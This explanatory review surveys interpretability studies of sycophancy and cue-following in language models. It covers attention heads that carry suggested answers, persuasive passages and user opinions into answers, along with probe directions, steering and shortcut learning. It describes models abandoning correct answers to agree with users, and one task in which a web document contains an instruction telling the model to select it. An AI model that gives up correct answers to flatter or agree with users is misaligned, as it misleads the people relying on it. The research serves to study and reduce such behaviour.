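To find the heads responsible, Gupta and colleagues searched a band of middle layers in each model. They reset one head at a time to its output on the same question without the cue and ranked the heads by how many flips each one reversed. They then reset the top heads together on other flips, with all four cue types pooled.

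| Model | Flips reversed by top 8 heads | By top 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so fewer than 1% of them are enough to undo most of the flips. (Its 92% is probably a little too high, because a fifth of its test flips had also served to select the heads.)

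Gupta and colleagues sort the heads by where they attend from the last token, at which the model produces its answer. They call a head a reader if its strongest attention most often falls on the letter of the cued option. They call a head a writer if resetting it reverses many flips but its strongest attention is usually on some other token. The evidence is thin that readers play the part their name suggests, which is to pick up the cue for writers to turn into an answer. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, resetting any single named reader reverses almost no flips, and only one of Llama's three named readers is among its top eight heads.

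The evidence for a path from readers to writers comes from only one model, Gemma-2-2b. Resetting three early readers reversed 17 of 76 flips, but only 1 when the writers' outputs were held fixed at their values with the cue. So the readers act through the writers. However, resetting three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 flips, and 3 with the writers held fixed, so the writers pass on much more than the readers' signal.

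### Leaving one cue type out

Gupta and colleagues chose these eight heads using all four cue types together, so the set could combine separate heads for each type. To test this, they ranked the heads using only three cue types, then reset the top eight on flips from the fourth. If each cue type had its own heads, resetting these eight should have reversed almost none of those flips.

| Cue type left out of the selection | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
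|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 90% | 75% |
| Fake earlier answer | 98% | 60% |
| Irrelevant fact | 81% | 69% |
| Wrong example | 93% | 69% |

Random heads reversed 1% to 6% on average. Heads that Gupta and colleagues selected on all four types reversed 92% in Llama and 69% in Gemma, so leaving a type out made little difference. Relative to these pooled figures, the transfer ratio $T$ is about 0.87 even for the weakest result in each model.

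This is stronger evidence than an overlap between lists of top heads, because it measures an effect on a cue that wasn't used to select the heads. The lists also overlapped, with Llama's top two heads and Gemma's top three staying the same whichever cue type was left out.

Each figure in the table is based on only 32 to 40 flips. For the 60% figure, the true value could easily lie between 45% and 75%, so the differences between cue types in Gemma may be noise. Each figure also pools the four question sets, so the test shows transfer between cues but not whether heads chosen on logic puzzles would work on exam questions.

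### Where the effect is weaker

In Qwen-2.5-14B, even 16 heads reverse only 58% of flips. The cue's effect seems more spread out in this model, but part of the gap could come from the method. Gupta and colleagues ranked the model's heads on two cue types and tested them on all four, so they may have missed heads that matter mainly for the other two.

The heads also matter much less when the model has to write an answer instead of choosing a letter. Gupta and colleagues used open trivia questions in which the user states a wrong belief, and compared the probabilities of the correct and wrong answers after the words "The answer is". The belief flipped 154 of the 218 answers that Gemma-2-2b had got right and 56 of the 220 that Llama-3.1-8B had got right. Resetting the heads found on multiple-choice questions reversed 16% of these flips in Gemma, compared with 1% to 7% for random sets of heads.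 In Llama it reversed 4 of the 56, one more than the best random set. Resetting only Llama's writers reversed 10, or 18%.

An intermediate test helps explain the drop. The options stayed in the prompt, but the cue gave the wrong option's content without its letter, and the model had to answer with an option's text. The heads then reversed 20% of flips in Gemma and 15% in Llama, compared with 4% and 0.3% for random heads. Without letters in the cue and answer, the heads therefore lose most of their effect, but not all of it. This is a reason to suspect that some of them are part of the mechanism the models use to answer multiple-choice questions.

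### The same heads in a study of persuasion

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied longer and more elaborate cues. Each prompt contained one of 489 factual questions, then a passage that argued for a wrong answer through logic, credibility or emotion, then four answer options. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a neutral version of the prompt and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

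In Llama-3-8B, resetting L17.H24 (head 24 in layer 17) raised the probability by 47 percentage points, compared with 12 for the next best head. In OLMo-2-7B, resetting L18.H19 raised it by 36 points, compared with 11 for the next best head. Gupta and colleagues had found the same two heads to be the strongest in Llama and OLMo. Two of Llama's other writers, L15.H8 and L15.H11, are also among the ten strongest heads for persuasion.

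Both teams used the same OLMo model, so two unrelated searches would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the same top head. Gupta and colleagues used a later version of Llama, but a chance match is hardly more likely there.

L17.H24 also had the largest effect in a second task, in which the model chooses the best of four web documents. One document contains an instruction to select it, which is very different from an emotional appeal. In some other models, the results for the two tasks match less closely. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, the strongest head for persuasion came second on the web documents.

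Sun and colleagues also found that the output of L17.H24 falls into four clusters, one for each option. When persuasion succeeds, the output moves from the correct option's cluster to the wrong one's. The head seems to copy whichever option it attends to. Restoring only its original attention pattern, with everything else left as in the persuasive prompt, raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 points, almost as much as restoring its whole output.

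What the head attends to depends mostly on one number per option. If $r_q$ is the vector at the last token and $r_j$ is the vector at the end of option $j$, the attention score is approximately

$$s_j \approx (u_q \cdot r_q)\; c\; (u_k \cdot r_j),$$

where $u_q$ and $u_k$ are fixed directions and $c$ is a positive constant. The first factor is the same for all options and was positive on the prompts they tested, so the option with the largest $u_k \cdot r_j$ gets the most attention. Heads in earlier layers read keywords in the persuasive passage and change this number at the options. When Sun and colleagues raised the number artificially for one option, the model chose that option more often.

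The earlier heads seem to do more than match a name in the passage to the same name among the options. Replacing the names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, reduced persuasion's success rate by 13 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, but the same heads still had the largest effects.

### Do these heads simply choose an option?

These heads may instead select an option in any multiple-choice question, in which case they would pass the leave-one-out test without being specific to misleading cues.

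This rival reading is largely right for L17.H24. Sun and colleagues tested their heads on BBQ, a benchmark in which a short text first leaves a question open, so the correct answer is that one can't tell. An added sentence or two then shows that the answer is a particular person, so the model should change its answer. Sun and colleagues took 500 such pairs per model and copied the output of one head at a time from the prompt with the added text into the prompt without it. L17.H24 had the largest effect of Llama's 1,024 heads, and copying it alone produced the answer supported by the added text in 45% of the pairs. In OLMo, L18.H19 had the second largest effect and did so in 40%.

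So the head that carries a misleading appeal through to the answer also carries good evidence. This fits the earlier result that disabling L18.H19 in OLMo lowers accuracy on questions without any cue. Sun and colleagues found that these heads attend mainly to the end of each option's text and copy which option it is, so "selecting a letter" doesn't quite describe what they do. Other researchers had described heads that attend to the letters themselves.

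The rival reading fails for a group of heads in earlier layers. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. They separated the two kinds of head with a control that changes the answer letter without any cue. They used three versions of each question:

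1. In the plain version, the model correctly answers D.
2. In the opinion version, the user says that the answer is B, and the model answers B.
3. In the swapped version, nobody states an opinion, but the labels B and D have changed places, so B is now correct and the model answers B.

They copied activations at the last token from the plain version into each of the other two and checked whether the answer moved back to D. A head that only selects an option should matter in both versions, and a head that carries the user's opinion should matter only in the opinion version.

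In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the whole residual stream into the swapped version had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17 on. In the opinion version, the effect began around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer. From layer 17 on, the effects of individual heads in the two versions are strongly correlated ($r = 0.85$), as one would expect of heads that retrieve answers in general. Up to layer 16, the correlation is weak ($r = 0.26$), and some heads have a large effect only when the user has stated an opinion.

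Chen and colleagues call these early heads opinion heads. They chose questions on which the opinion changed the model's answer, and resetting the four strongest heads cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The effect is spread across more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where resetting ten heads cut the share to 19% and 23%, respectively.

Chen and colleagues also found that zeroing a single opinion head in Llama raised accuracy on the opinion version by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the plain version by at most 6. Zeroing a head that every answer depends on would have lowered accuracy on the plain version much more.

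This seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' finding that disabling the best single head hardly reduced cue-following in four of five models. Their study replaced a head's output with its average instead of zero and searched only 40 to 50 heads per model. Chen and colleagues also tested only questions where the opinion had already misled the model, so accuracy had more room to improve. These differences might explain the conflict, but nobody has compared the two procedures on the same heads and questions.

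The six heads that Gupta and colleagues name in Llama-3.1-8B, three readers and three writers, fall on both sides of the layer boundary. Three are in layers 15 and 16 (L15.H8, L15.H11 and L16.H19), where Chen and colleagues found opinion heads. The other three, including L17.H24, are in layers 17 to 20, where the model retrieves answers. Judging only by depth, the six seem to be a mixture of opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads. If so, a leave-one-out score of 90% could come from early heads that respond to several kinds of misleading cue, from late heads that respond to everything, or from both.

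One could separate these explanations by repeating the leave-one-out test with only heads from layers 10 to 16 and checking that these heads have no effect when the labels are swapped. If heads chosen on the other three cue types still reversed most of the flips caused by irrelevant facts, the cue types would share more than the last steps of answering.

The two mechanisms also differ in how the cue reaches the selecting heads. In Sun and colleagues' account, earlier heads change the vectors at the options. Chen and colleagues find the opinion represented at the last token, from which the selecting heads attend to earlier tokens. Each team tested the early stage mainly at the position where it found the effect, and both routes could exist in one model. For example, a long argument about Herodotus may change how the model represents the Herodotus option, while "I believe the answer is (B)"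 may only affect where the selecting heads attend from the last token.

### Different ways of disagreeing with the model

Chen and colleagues tested whether the opinion heads depend on how the user states the opinion. They used three variations:

- In free-form trivia questions, the user names a wrong answer and there are no options.
- In a two-turn conversation, the model first answers correctly and the user then proposes a different option.
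- In the third, the user describes the wrong option without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest element.

In each case, eight of the ten strongest early heads in Llama were the same as for the original opinion, and the effects of all the early heads were strongly correlated ($r$ between 0.73 and 0.86). The third variation shows that the heads don't simply copy a word or letter from the user's sentence.

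Chen and colleagues' result for trivia questions differs from that of Gupta and colleagues, whose heads had little effect on free-form answers. This is plausibly because Gupta and colleagues included late heads chosen for their effect on answer letters, while Chen and colleagues ranked only early heads. The measurements also differ, since Chen and colleagues compared how heads rank in the two formats. They didn't reset the heads selected on multiple-choice questions and measure how many free-form errors this corrected, so their result is weaker evidence of transfer than the leave-one-out test.

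In another experiment, Chen and colleagues took a head's output from one trivia question and inserted it into an unrelated one. Output from the late heads transferred the first question's wrong answer, but the effect was only about a fifth as large for the opinion heads. The opinion heads thus seem to carry mostly a reference to something in their own prompt, which later heads have to look up.

The overlap is smaller when the user expresses doubt without proposing an answer ("Are you sure?"). In Llama, the ten strongest early heads for doubt and for a stated opinion had only four in common, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Some heads that didn't promote agreement with a stated opinion pushed the model away from its first answer when the user expressed doubt. A probe could read the original correct answer from several of these heads, so Chen and colleagues suggest that the heads suppress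 the answer. The paper describes the heads for doubt as a distinct set, but "partly distinct" would be more accurate, since two random sets of ten among the 544 heads in those layers would share only 0.2 heads on average. Mistral gave a similar result, while Gemma changed its answer too rarely after such doubts for a comparison.

Gupta and colleagues ran a related test with the heads they had found using single-turn cues. After the model answered correctly, the user challenged the answer, and the researchers inserted a fixed reply as the model's own before the final question. The model then retracted its correct answer in a little over a third of cases. Resetting the heads to their output on the single-turn question reversed 75% of retractions in Gemma-2-2b and 44% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with at most 3% for random heads. The Llama result fell below the 50% threshold for success that they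 had set before running the test.

Resetting the writers alone reversed 46% in Llama and 47% in Gemma, while resetting the readers alone reversed none in Llama and 30% in Gemma. The lower total in Llama fits the finding that doubt partly uses other heads in that model. Even the 75% in Gemma may overstate how much the heads for cues and doubt overlap, because the fixed reply names another option in about 40% of the items. For those items, the test resembles the cue in which the prompt attributes an earlier answer to the model.

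Blocking attention to both the challenge and the fixed reply in six middle layers removed retraction almost completely in both models, while doing so in six random layers had no effect. Blocking attention to the challenge alone left most retractions in place, even when applied in every layer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports attention patterns in Gemma-3 that are consistent with this. The 32 heads where a probe best detected sycophancy attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, where the user disagrees, while the 32 worst attended more evenly to the whole dialogue.

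### Heads that respond to false statements

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) also reports a small set of shared heads behind sycophancy, but these heads seem to have a different function. In one set of prompts, the user proposes a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" The other set asks whether a statement is true or false. For each set, Pandey scored every head by how much its average output differed between false and true content. The top heads for the two sets overlapped by 40% to 87% in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 were the same.

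Zeroing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the model's agreement with users' wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions stayed at about 70%. Agreement should have fallen if the heads carried the user's opinion to the answer. The increase suggests that they signal that something is wrong, which helps the model avoid agreeing with the user's wrong opinions.

Chen and colleagues explain why the method would find such heads. Both versions of Pandey's first prompt contain an opinion, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels the model's response to the presence of an opinion and leaves the difference between true and false. Chen's and Gupta's teams instead compare prompts with and without the cue, which preserves the response to it.

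The named heads also differ. Pandey's main example in Gemma-2-2B is L15.H6, which isn't among the seven heads that Gupta and colleagues found in that model. The top shared heads in Gemma attend to nearly the same tokens whether the user is right or wrong, so the difference must be in what they read from those tokens. L17.H24, by contrast, passes on persuasion mainly by attending to a different option.

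Removing the shared heads doesn't have the same effect in every model. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing them lowered agreement by 61 percentage points instead of raising it. So a head's place in a shared list doesn't determine whether disabling it will make a model more or less sycophantic. (Pandey also finds that the heads write along a different direction when the user's opinion is a matter of taste.)

The overlap also depends on how the heads are ranked. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tasks shared 21 of their top 32 heads when Pandey ranked heads by the difference in their outputs, but only 3 of their top 15 when Pandey ranked them by the effect of activation patching. Three is still more than the 0.2 expected by chance, but the smaller overlap suggests that many of the shared heads in Llama respond to false statements in both tasks but have little effect on the answer in at least one of them.

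## Does each cue have its own direction?

Two cues can share an attention head without sharing a signal, because a head writes a vector with many dimensions. Suppose a head's output has only two. A user's suggestion makes the head write (2, 0), an irrelevant fact makes it write (0, 2), and the wrong option's lead over the right one grows by the sum of the two numbers. Each cue then adds 2 to the lead, although the two vectors are perpendicular. An edit can affect both cues or only one:

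| Edit | Push from the suggestion | Push from the fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Switch the head off | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the suggestion's direction | 0 | 2 |
| Subtract the vector (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Switching the head off would suggest that the cues share a mechanism, but removing one direction would suggest that they don't. A probe that detects the suggestion uses only the first number, so it can't detect the fact. The last row shows steering, which adds or subtracts a fixed vector regardless of what the activation contains. Here it weakens both cues because (1, 0) pushes towards the wrong option. Steering can therefore transfer between cues whose directions have nothing in common.

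### Physics problems with an irrelevant detail

*Confidence Without Cause* found something like this in Qwen2.5-7B. Its benchmark, DECOY, has 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions of one problem that differ only in an irrelevant detail. In one family, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and only the area of the laboratory floor changes, from 10 to 20, 40 or 80 square metres. A computer algebra program certifies that the detail can't affect the answer, usually by checking that its symbol is absent from the formula for the answer.

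The benchmark measures the model's confidence in the correct answer $y^*$. If $x_0$ is the base version and $x_1$ to $x_3$ are the others, a family's sensitivity is the largest drop in log-probability:

$$S = \max_{j}\,\bigl[\log p(y^* \mid x_0) - \log p(y^* \mid x_j)\bigr].$$

Qwen correctly answers 36 joules whatever the floor area, but $S$ is 1.03, so the probability of that answer falls by a factor of 2.8. A family counts as sensitive if $S$ is at least 0.5, which corresponds to a factor of 1.65. Half of the 140 labelled families reached this threshold in Qwen and 23% did in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 25 families were sensitive in both.

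| Type of detail | Example | Sensitive families in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant variable | Temperature of a wall near a circling object | 12 of 35 |
| Distractor with the answer's units | Torque of a separate machine | 53 of 100 |
| Restated units | 200 W written as 0.2 kW | 5 of 5 |

The largest drops tend to occur when the distractor nearly equals the answer. In one problem the correct torque is 6.928 N·m, and a distractor torque of 6.9 N·m from a separate machine lowers the correct answer's log-probability by 10. But Qwen gets all four versions of this problem wrong, and the exact string "6.928 N*m" was already extremely improbable. With the 6.9 distractor it answers 6.84, closer to the correct value than the 13.86 and 8 it gives in the other versions. So a high $S$ doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer, and these results aren't directly comparable with counts of flips.

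To find the responsible components, the researchers knocked out attention heads and measured the effect on 20 families that were strongly sensitive to distractors with the answer's units. If $S'$ is the sensitivity after the knockout, the recovery is $(S - S')/S$. A recovery of 1 means the drop disappeared. A recovery above 1 means $S'$ is negative, so the correct answer is more probable with every distractor than in the base version. Knocking out four heads in layer 16 gave a mean recovery of 1.87. A family would have this recovery if, for example, $S$ went from 2 to −1.74.

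This is closer to reversing the sensitivity than to cancelling it, as the paper describes it, because a model that ignored the distractor would have a recovery of exactly 1. When the researchers capped each family's recovery at 1, the mean was 0.97. This shows that the original drop disappeared in nearly every family, but the cap hides the new dependence in the opposite direction.

One of the four heads, head 11, gave 1.85 on its own. Random perturbations of the same size gave 0.02, and accuracy on 40 other families hardly changed, from 70% to 71%. A knockout in layer 10 gave 0.37, so part of the effect may not be specific to layer 16. Head 11 gave only 0.54 in layer 15 and −0.05 in layer 17, from which the paper concludes that the effect is confined to one layer. But heads with the same number in different layers are separate components with their own weights, so this comparison is weak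 evidence about the neighbouring layers as a whole.

The researchers then tested the four heads on ten families not used to select them. All five families with irrelevant variables recovered by more than 0.5, while four of the five with restated units recovered by less than 0.35. The heads therefore transfer from one type of distractor to another but mostly not to restated units, where the model may simply split probability between "200 W" and the form in the prompt. Five families of each type are too few to estimate the size of these effects.

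Two other models showed no reliable effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, knocking out several heads in layer 21 gave a mean recovery of 1.75, but the 95% interval ran from −3.5 to 6.7. Recovery is unstable when the original drop, $S$, is small. If $S$ is 0.1, a change of 0.5 gives a recovery of 5. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, the recovery was 0.09. The search covered only some sites, so both models could still have a few shared heads elsewhere.

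### What a cosine near zero can show

The same study trained probes to predict from Qwen's activations whether a family is sensitive. In layer 16, the directions for irrelevant variables and for distractors with the answer's units were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.018, as noted earlier). A probe trained on the first type had an AUROC of 0.45 on the second, and a probe trained on the second had 0.51 on the first. The researchers conclude that the two cue types have separate signals.

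The cosine is weak evidence for this because noise alone can make it small. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) gives a formula for how similar two estimates of the *same* direction should be. Take $n$ examples of each of two classes, split them into halves and compute the difference between the class means in each half. If the activations have $d$ dimensions and the true means are $\rho$ standard deviations apart, the expected cosine between the two differences is about

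$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}.$$

With Qwen's 3,584 dimensions, 24 examples per class and means 5 standard deviations apart, the expected cosine between the two estimates is only 0.04. Yet under the same assumptions, each estimate would have an AUROC of about 0.76 on new data. Two useful probes for the same signal can therefore look perpendicular.

The failed transfer is better evidence, since two noisy probes for the same signal should still do better than chance on each other's data. But only 12 of the families with irrelevant variables were sensitive, so sampling error could move the score of 0.51 by about 0.2 in either direction. A probe trained on so few sensitive families may also work poorly on its own cue type, in which case its failure on the other type would mean little.

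A plain cosine can also be low because it gives equal weight to every dimension, including those in which activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) weights the dimensions by their covariance $\Sigma$ in the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

For example, the probe vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a plain cosine of −0.6. If the first dimension has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, the weighted cosine is 0.92, because the outputs of both probes depend mostly on the first dimension. In that study, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well truthfulness probes transferred between domains, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

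Whether cues appear to have separate directions also depends on how researchers compute those directions. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for six properties. The trained probes were almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine below 0.06 in all five models. But a single component explained 68% to 97% of the variance in the average activation shifts, which suggests that the six properties mostly moved the activations in the same way. A probe's direction can leave out this shared shift when the shift doesn't help separate the probe's two classes.

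Probes at the last token also don't measure what head 11 writes. A more direct test would record how that head's output changes when the distractor changes, then compare these changes across cue types.

### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) also looked for separate directions for three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim (sycophantic agreement), agreeing with a true claim (genuine agreement) and flattering the user. They used only questions the model could answer correctly by itself, such as 18 − 12. They computed each behaviour's direction as the average activation when the behaviour is present minus the average when it is absent.

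In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the directions partly realigned from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both in every layer.

The divergence between the two kinds of agreement doesn't require two separate mechanisms for agreeing. Suppose the model adds a vector $u$ whenever it agrees and a perpendicular vector $v$ whenever its answer is true. The activations are then $u$ for sycophantic agreement, $u + v$ for genuine agreement and $v$ for correctly disagreeing. If these cases are equally common, subtracting the average of the other two gives the directions

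$$\tfrac{1}{2}u - v \quad\text{(sycophantic)}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}u + \tfrac{1}{2}v \quad\text{(genuine)}.$$

In early layers, before the model has computed whether the answer is true, $v$ is zero and the two directions coincide. Once $v$ is about 0.7 times as long as $u$, the two directions are perpendicular. So one agreement signal combined with one truth signal would produce the same pattern.

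Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered the model. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while the largest effect on another behaviour averaged 1.0 point. Subtracting the direction for genuine agreement had little effect on sycophantic agreement. However, the unsteered model already agreed with nearly all true claims and almost no false ones. A single direction for agreement in general might therefore have passed both tests, because adding it could raise only sycophantic agreement and subtracting it could lower only genuine agreement.

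The TruthfulQA test is more informative because the model agreed with 49.8% of the misinformation before steering, so steering could raise or lower that rate. Steering still changed the intended behaviour more than any other, by a factor of 4.5 for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 for genuine agreement, which supports a partial separation. The evidence that praise is separate is stronger, since steering towards sycophantic agreement could have increased flattery but hardly did. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed it by 39 points on average and another behaviour by 8.

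Whether two forms of sycophancy share a direction also depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in to the user on a fact with adopting the user's opinion. In Gemma-3-12B, the two steering directions had a cosine of 0.84, and probes trained on one form lost only 0.06 to 0.07 AUROC when applied to the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11, and the probes lost 0.22 to 0.30. Even in Llama, steering with the factual direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 19 percentage points, compared with 59 for the opinion direction.

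### The same cues measured by heads and by directions

Two studies with the same lead author and benchmark offer the clearest comparison between heads and directions. In their study of attention heads, Gupta and colleagues found that a few heads in Llama-3.1-8B carry most of the effect of four cues. Three months earlier, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues had looked for directions behind seven cue types, including those four, in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026). For each cue, they averaged the last token's activations over prompts where the cue flipped the model's answer and over prompts where it did not, and took the difference between the two averages as the cue's direction.

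These directions generalise across datasets. The researchers computed each cue's direction without one of the four question sets and used it to predict flips on that set. The mean AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.82 in the five models. Whether two cues have similar directions depends on the model, as these cosines show:

| Pair of cues | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer and irrelevant fact | 0.56 | 0.85 |
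| Suggested answer and wrong example | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant fact and wrong example | −0.10 | 0.79 |
| Suggested answer and fake earlier answer | −0.25 | 0.34 |

Noise accounts for some of the low values in Llama. Its directions for the wrong example had an average cosine of only 0.23 across datasets, so that cue's direction is poorly determined. But the directions for suggested answers and fake earlier answers were each consistent across datasets (0.62 and 0.77), and they still partly oppose each other. So these two cues seem to have different directions in Llama, even though both name an option as the answer.

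Steering gave different results. The researchers took cases where one cue had flipped the answer, subtracted another cue's direction, and counted how many answers returned to the correct option.

| Direction subtracted | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The same cue's | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Another cue's | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| Random | 0.8% | 4.4% |

The transfer ratio $T$ is 0.74 in Llama and 0.63 in Qwen, so transfer was at least as good in Llama, whose directions overlap less. This is possible because, as the last row of the two-dimensional example shows, subtracting a vector can weaken a cue with a perpendicular direction if both push the answer the same way. A low cosine between two cues' directions therefore doesn't show that the cues need separate edits. Still, each cue's own direction worked best on average, and it predicted flips better than a single direction pooled from the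 other cues in every case the researchers tested.

The results on heads and directions are compatible. Resetting a head removes every signal it writes, so it can undo the effects of several cues even if their directions differ. The directions also leave out most of the response to the cue's presence because, like Pandey's head scores, they come from prompts that all contain the cue. They capture whatever distinguishes questions where the model follows the cue from those where it doesn't, which could include the questions' difficulty.

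In Llama, the evidence therefore points more towards a shared set of heads whose output varies with the cue than towards one general signal for following cues. Qwen's directions are similar enough that the suggested answer, the irrelevant fact and the wrong example could plausibly share one signal.

### When the cue lines up with the task

A cue's direction can also overlap with the direction for the task itself. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposed this overlap as a warning sign that a shortcut will cause harm. Singh trained one probe for the correct label and one for the cue in every layer of two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. If $w_c$ and $w_s$ are the two probe vectors, the measure, called CDRE (correlation-dependent representational entanglement), is

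$$\text{CDRE} = |\cos(w_c, w_s)|.$$

Singh planted two cues in film-review sentences. One was capitalisation, with negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The other was a speaker label, with "Speaker 1:" before positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. The third cue, word overlap in MNLI, occurred naturally. When 99% of the training examples contained the capitalisation cue, Llama's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0% and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%.

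Singh then added a penalty to the training loss that discourages overlap between the two directions:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{CDRE}}.$$

The table shows accuracy on test sets where the cue was absent or didn't predict the label. These models had more training data than those in the first experiment.

| Cue | Model | Normal training | With penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | +10.0 |
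| Capitalisation | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | +10.0 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | +10.0 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | +10.0 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | −0.2 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | −0.2 |

According to Singh, the penalty helps only when the cue and the task overlap. At the end of normal training, CDRE was 0.28 and 0.23 for capitalisation but below 0.01 for the speaker prefix, although a probe could detect the prefix almost perfectly.

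These gains need an independent check before anyone relies on them. All four are exactly 10.0 points, across two models and two tasks, and both losses are exactly 0.2. Even if the true gain were the same everywhere, sampling error on about 2,000 test items would normally make the measured gains differ by a point or so. According to the methods section, every experiment used one random seed, 42. An appendix shows curves for three more seeds, but they are labeled "illustrative" in the plots.

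CDRE also doesn't separate harmful cues from harmless ones as neatly as Singh suggests. During training, Llama's CDRE values in the deeper layers were roughly 0.10 to 0.15 for word overlap and 0.09 to 0.15 for the speaker prefix, yet the penalty helped only with word overlap. The speaker prefix wasn't harmless either, since in the first set of experiments Llama showed a 30-point gap between sentences with a helpful prefix and sentences without one. A classifier can add up evidence from two perpendicular directions, so a cue can change the answer even if its direction doesn't align with the task's.

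### Which of two cues does a model learn?

These probe results all assume that the probe's direction is relevant to what the model does. Experiments from August 2026 tested part of this assumption by making two features compete. In one, a classifier based on Qwen3-1.7B learned to separate Spanish code from English prose. Either the language or the presence of code was enough to classify every training example correctly. The classifier then classified Spanish prose and English code by language.

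The experiments covered 37 features, from capital letters to lying, in 663 pairs. Each pair appeared in both possible combinations (Spanish code against English prose, and Spanish prose against English code), which gave 1,326 contests. To predict the winners, the researcher assigned each feature a strength $s$ so that

$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B,$$

where $D_{AB}$ is how strongly the classifier favours feature A over feature B, in log-odds, when the two disagree. Chess ratings work in a similar way. The strengths correctly predicted the winner in 92.4% of pairs left out of the fit for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for probes.

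For a probe, there is a simple reason why one feature wins. Suppose feature A shifts the average activation by $+a$ or $-a$ and feature B shifts it by $+b$ or $-b$. If the features always occur together in training, the two class averages are $a + b$ and $-(a + b)$, so the probe's direction is roughly $a + b$. Its score on a text where they disagree is

$$(a - b)\cdot(a + b) = |a|^2 - |b|^2.$$

The probe therefore follows whichever feature shifts the activations more. Its direction mixes the two features, even if it was meant to detect only one.

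Fine-tuned models often relied on other features. The rank correlation between the two sets of strengths was 0.63, and the results for individual pairs had a correlation of 0.52. Some of the biggest differences involved planted marks, such as the word "walnut" inserted once in a passage, which were much stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the activations would suggest. A single word hardly changes an average over the whole passage, but an attention head can pick it out.

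Probe results depend heavily on which tokens the probe reads. In three other models, the ranking from probes that averaged over the passage had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.71 with the original fine-tuning ranking, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for probes that read the token just before the answer. Singh's probes also average over all tokens, so their directions may differ from the ones the fine-tuned classifiers use. This problem is less serious for the DECOY probes and the directions for Gupta's seven cues, which come from the last token. Even so, adding the DECOY probe's direction to stable families, at twice the probe's own scale, made only 37% of them sensitive.

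The researcher who ran the August experiments is about 80% confident that the overall story is correct, but thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. An AI system did much of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The biggest worry is the generated passages, which the researcher only spot-checked.

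## What if the shortcut is spread over many components?

Resetting eight heads undoes most flips in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-14B even 16 heads undo little more than half, and no single head in Laya has a large effect. If many components carry a shortcut, removing a few of them may change nothing, and searches in two datasets may find different parts of one mechanism. Either result could be mistaken for evidence against sharing. Conversely, searches in two settings may find the same components because the model needs them for everything, which could be mistaken for evidence of a shared shortcut.

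### Where image classifiers keep a cue

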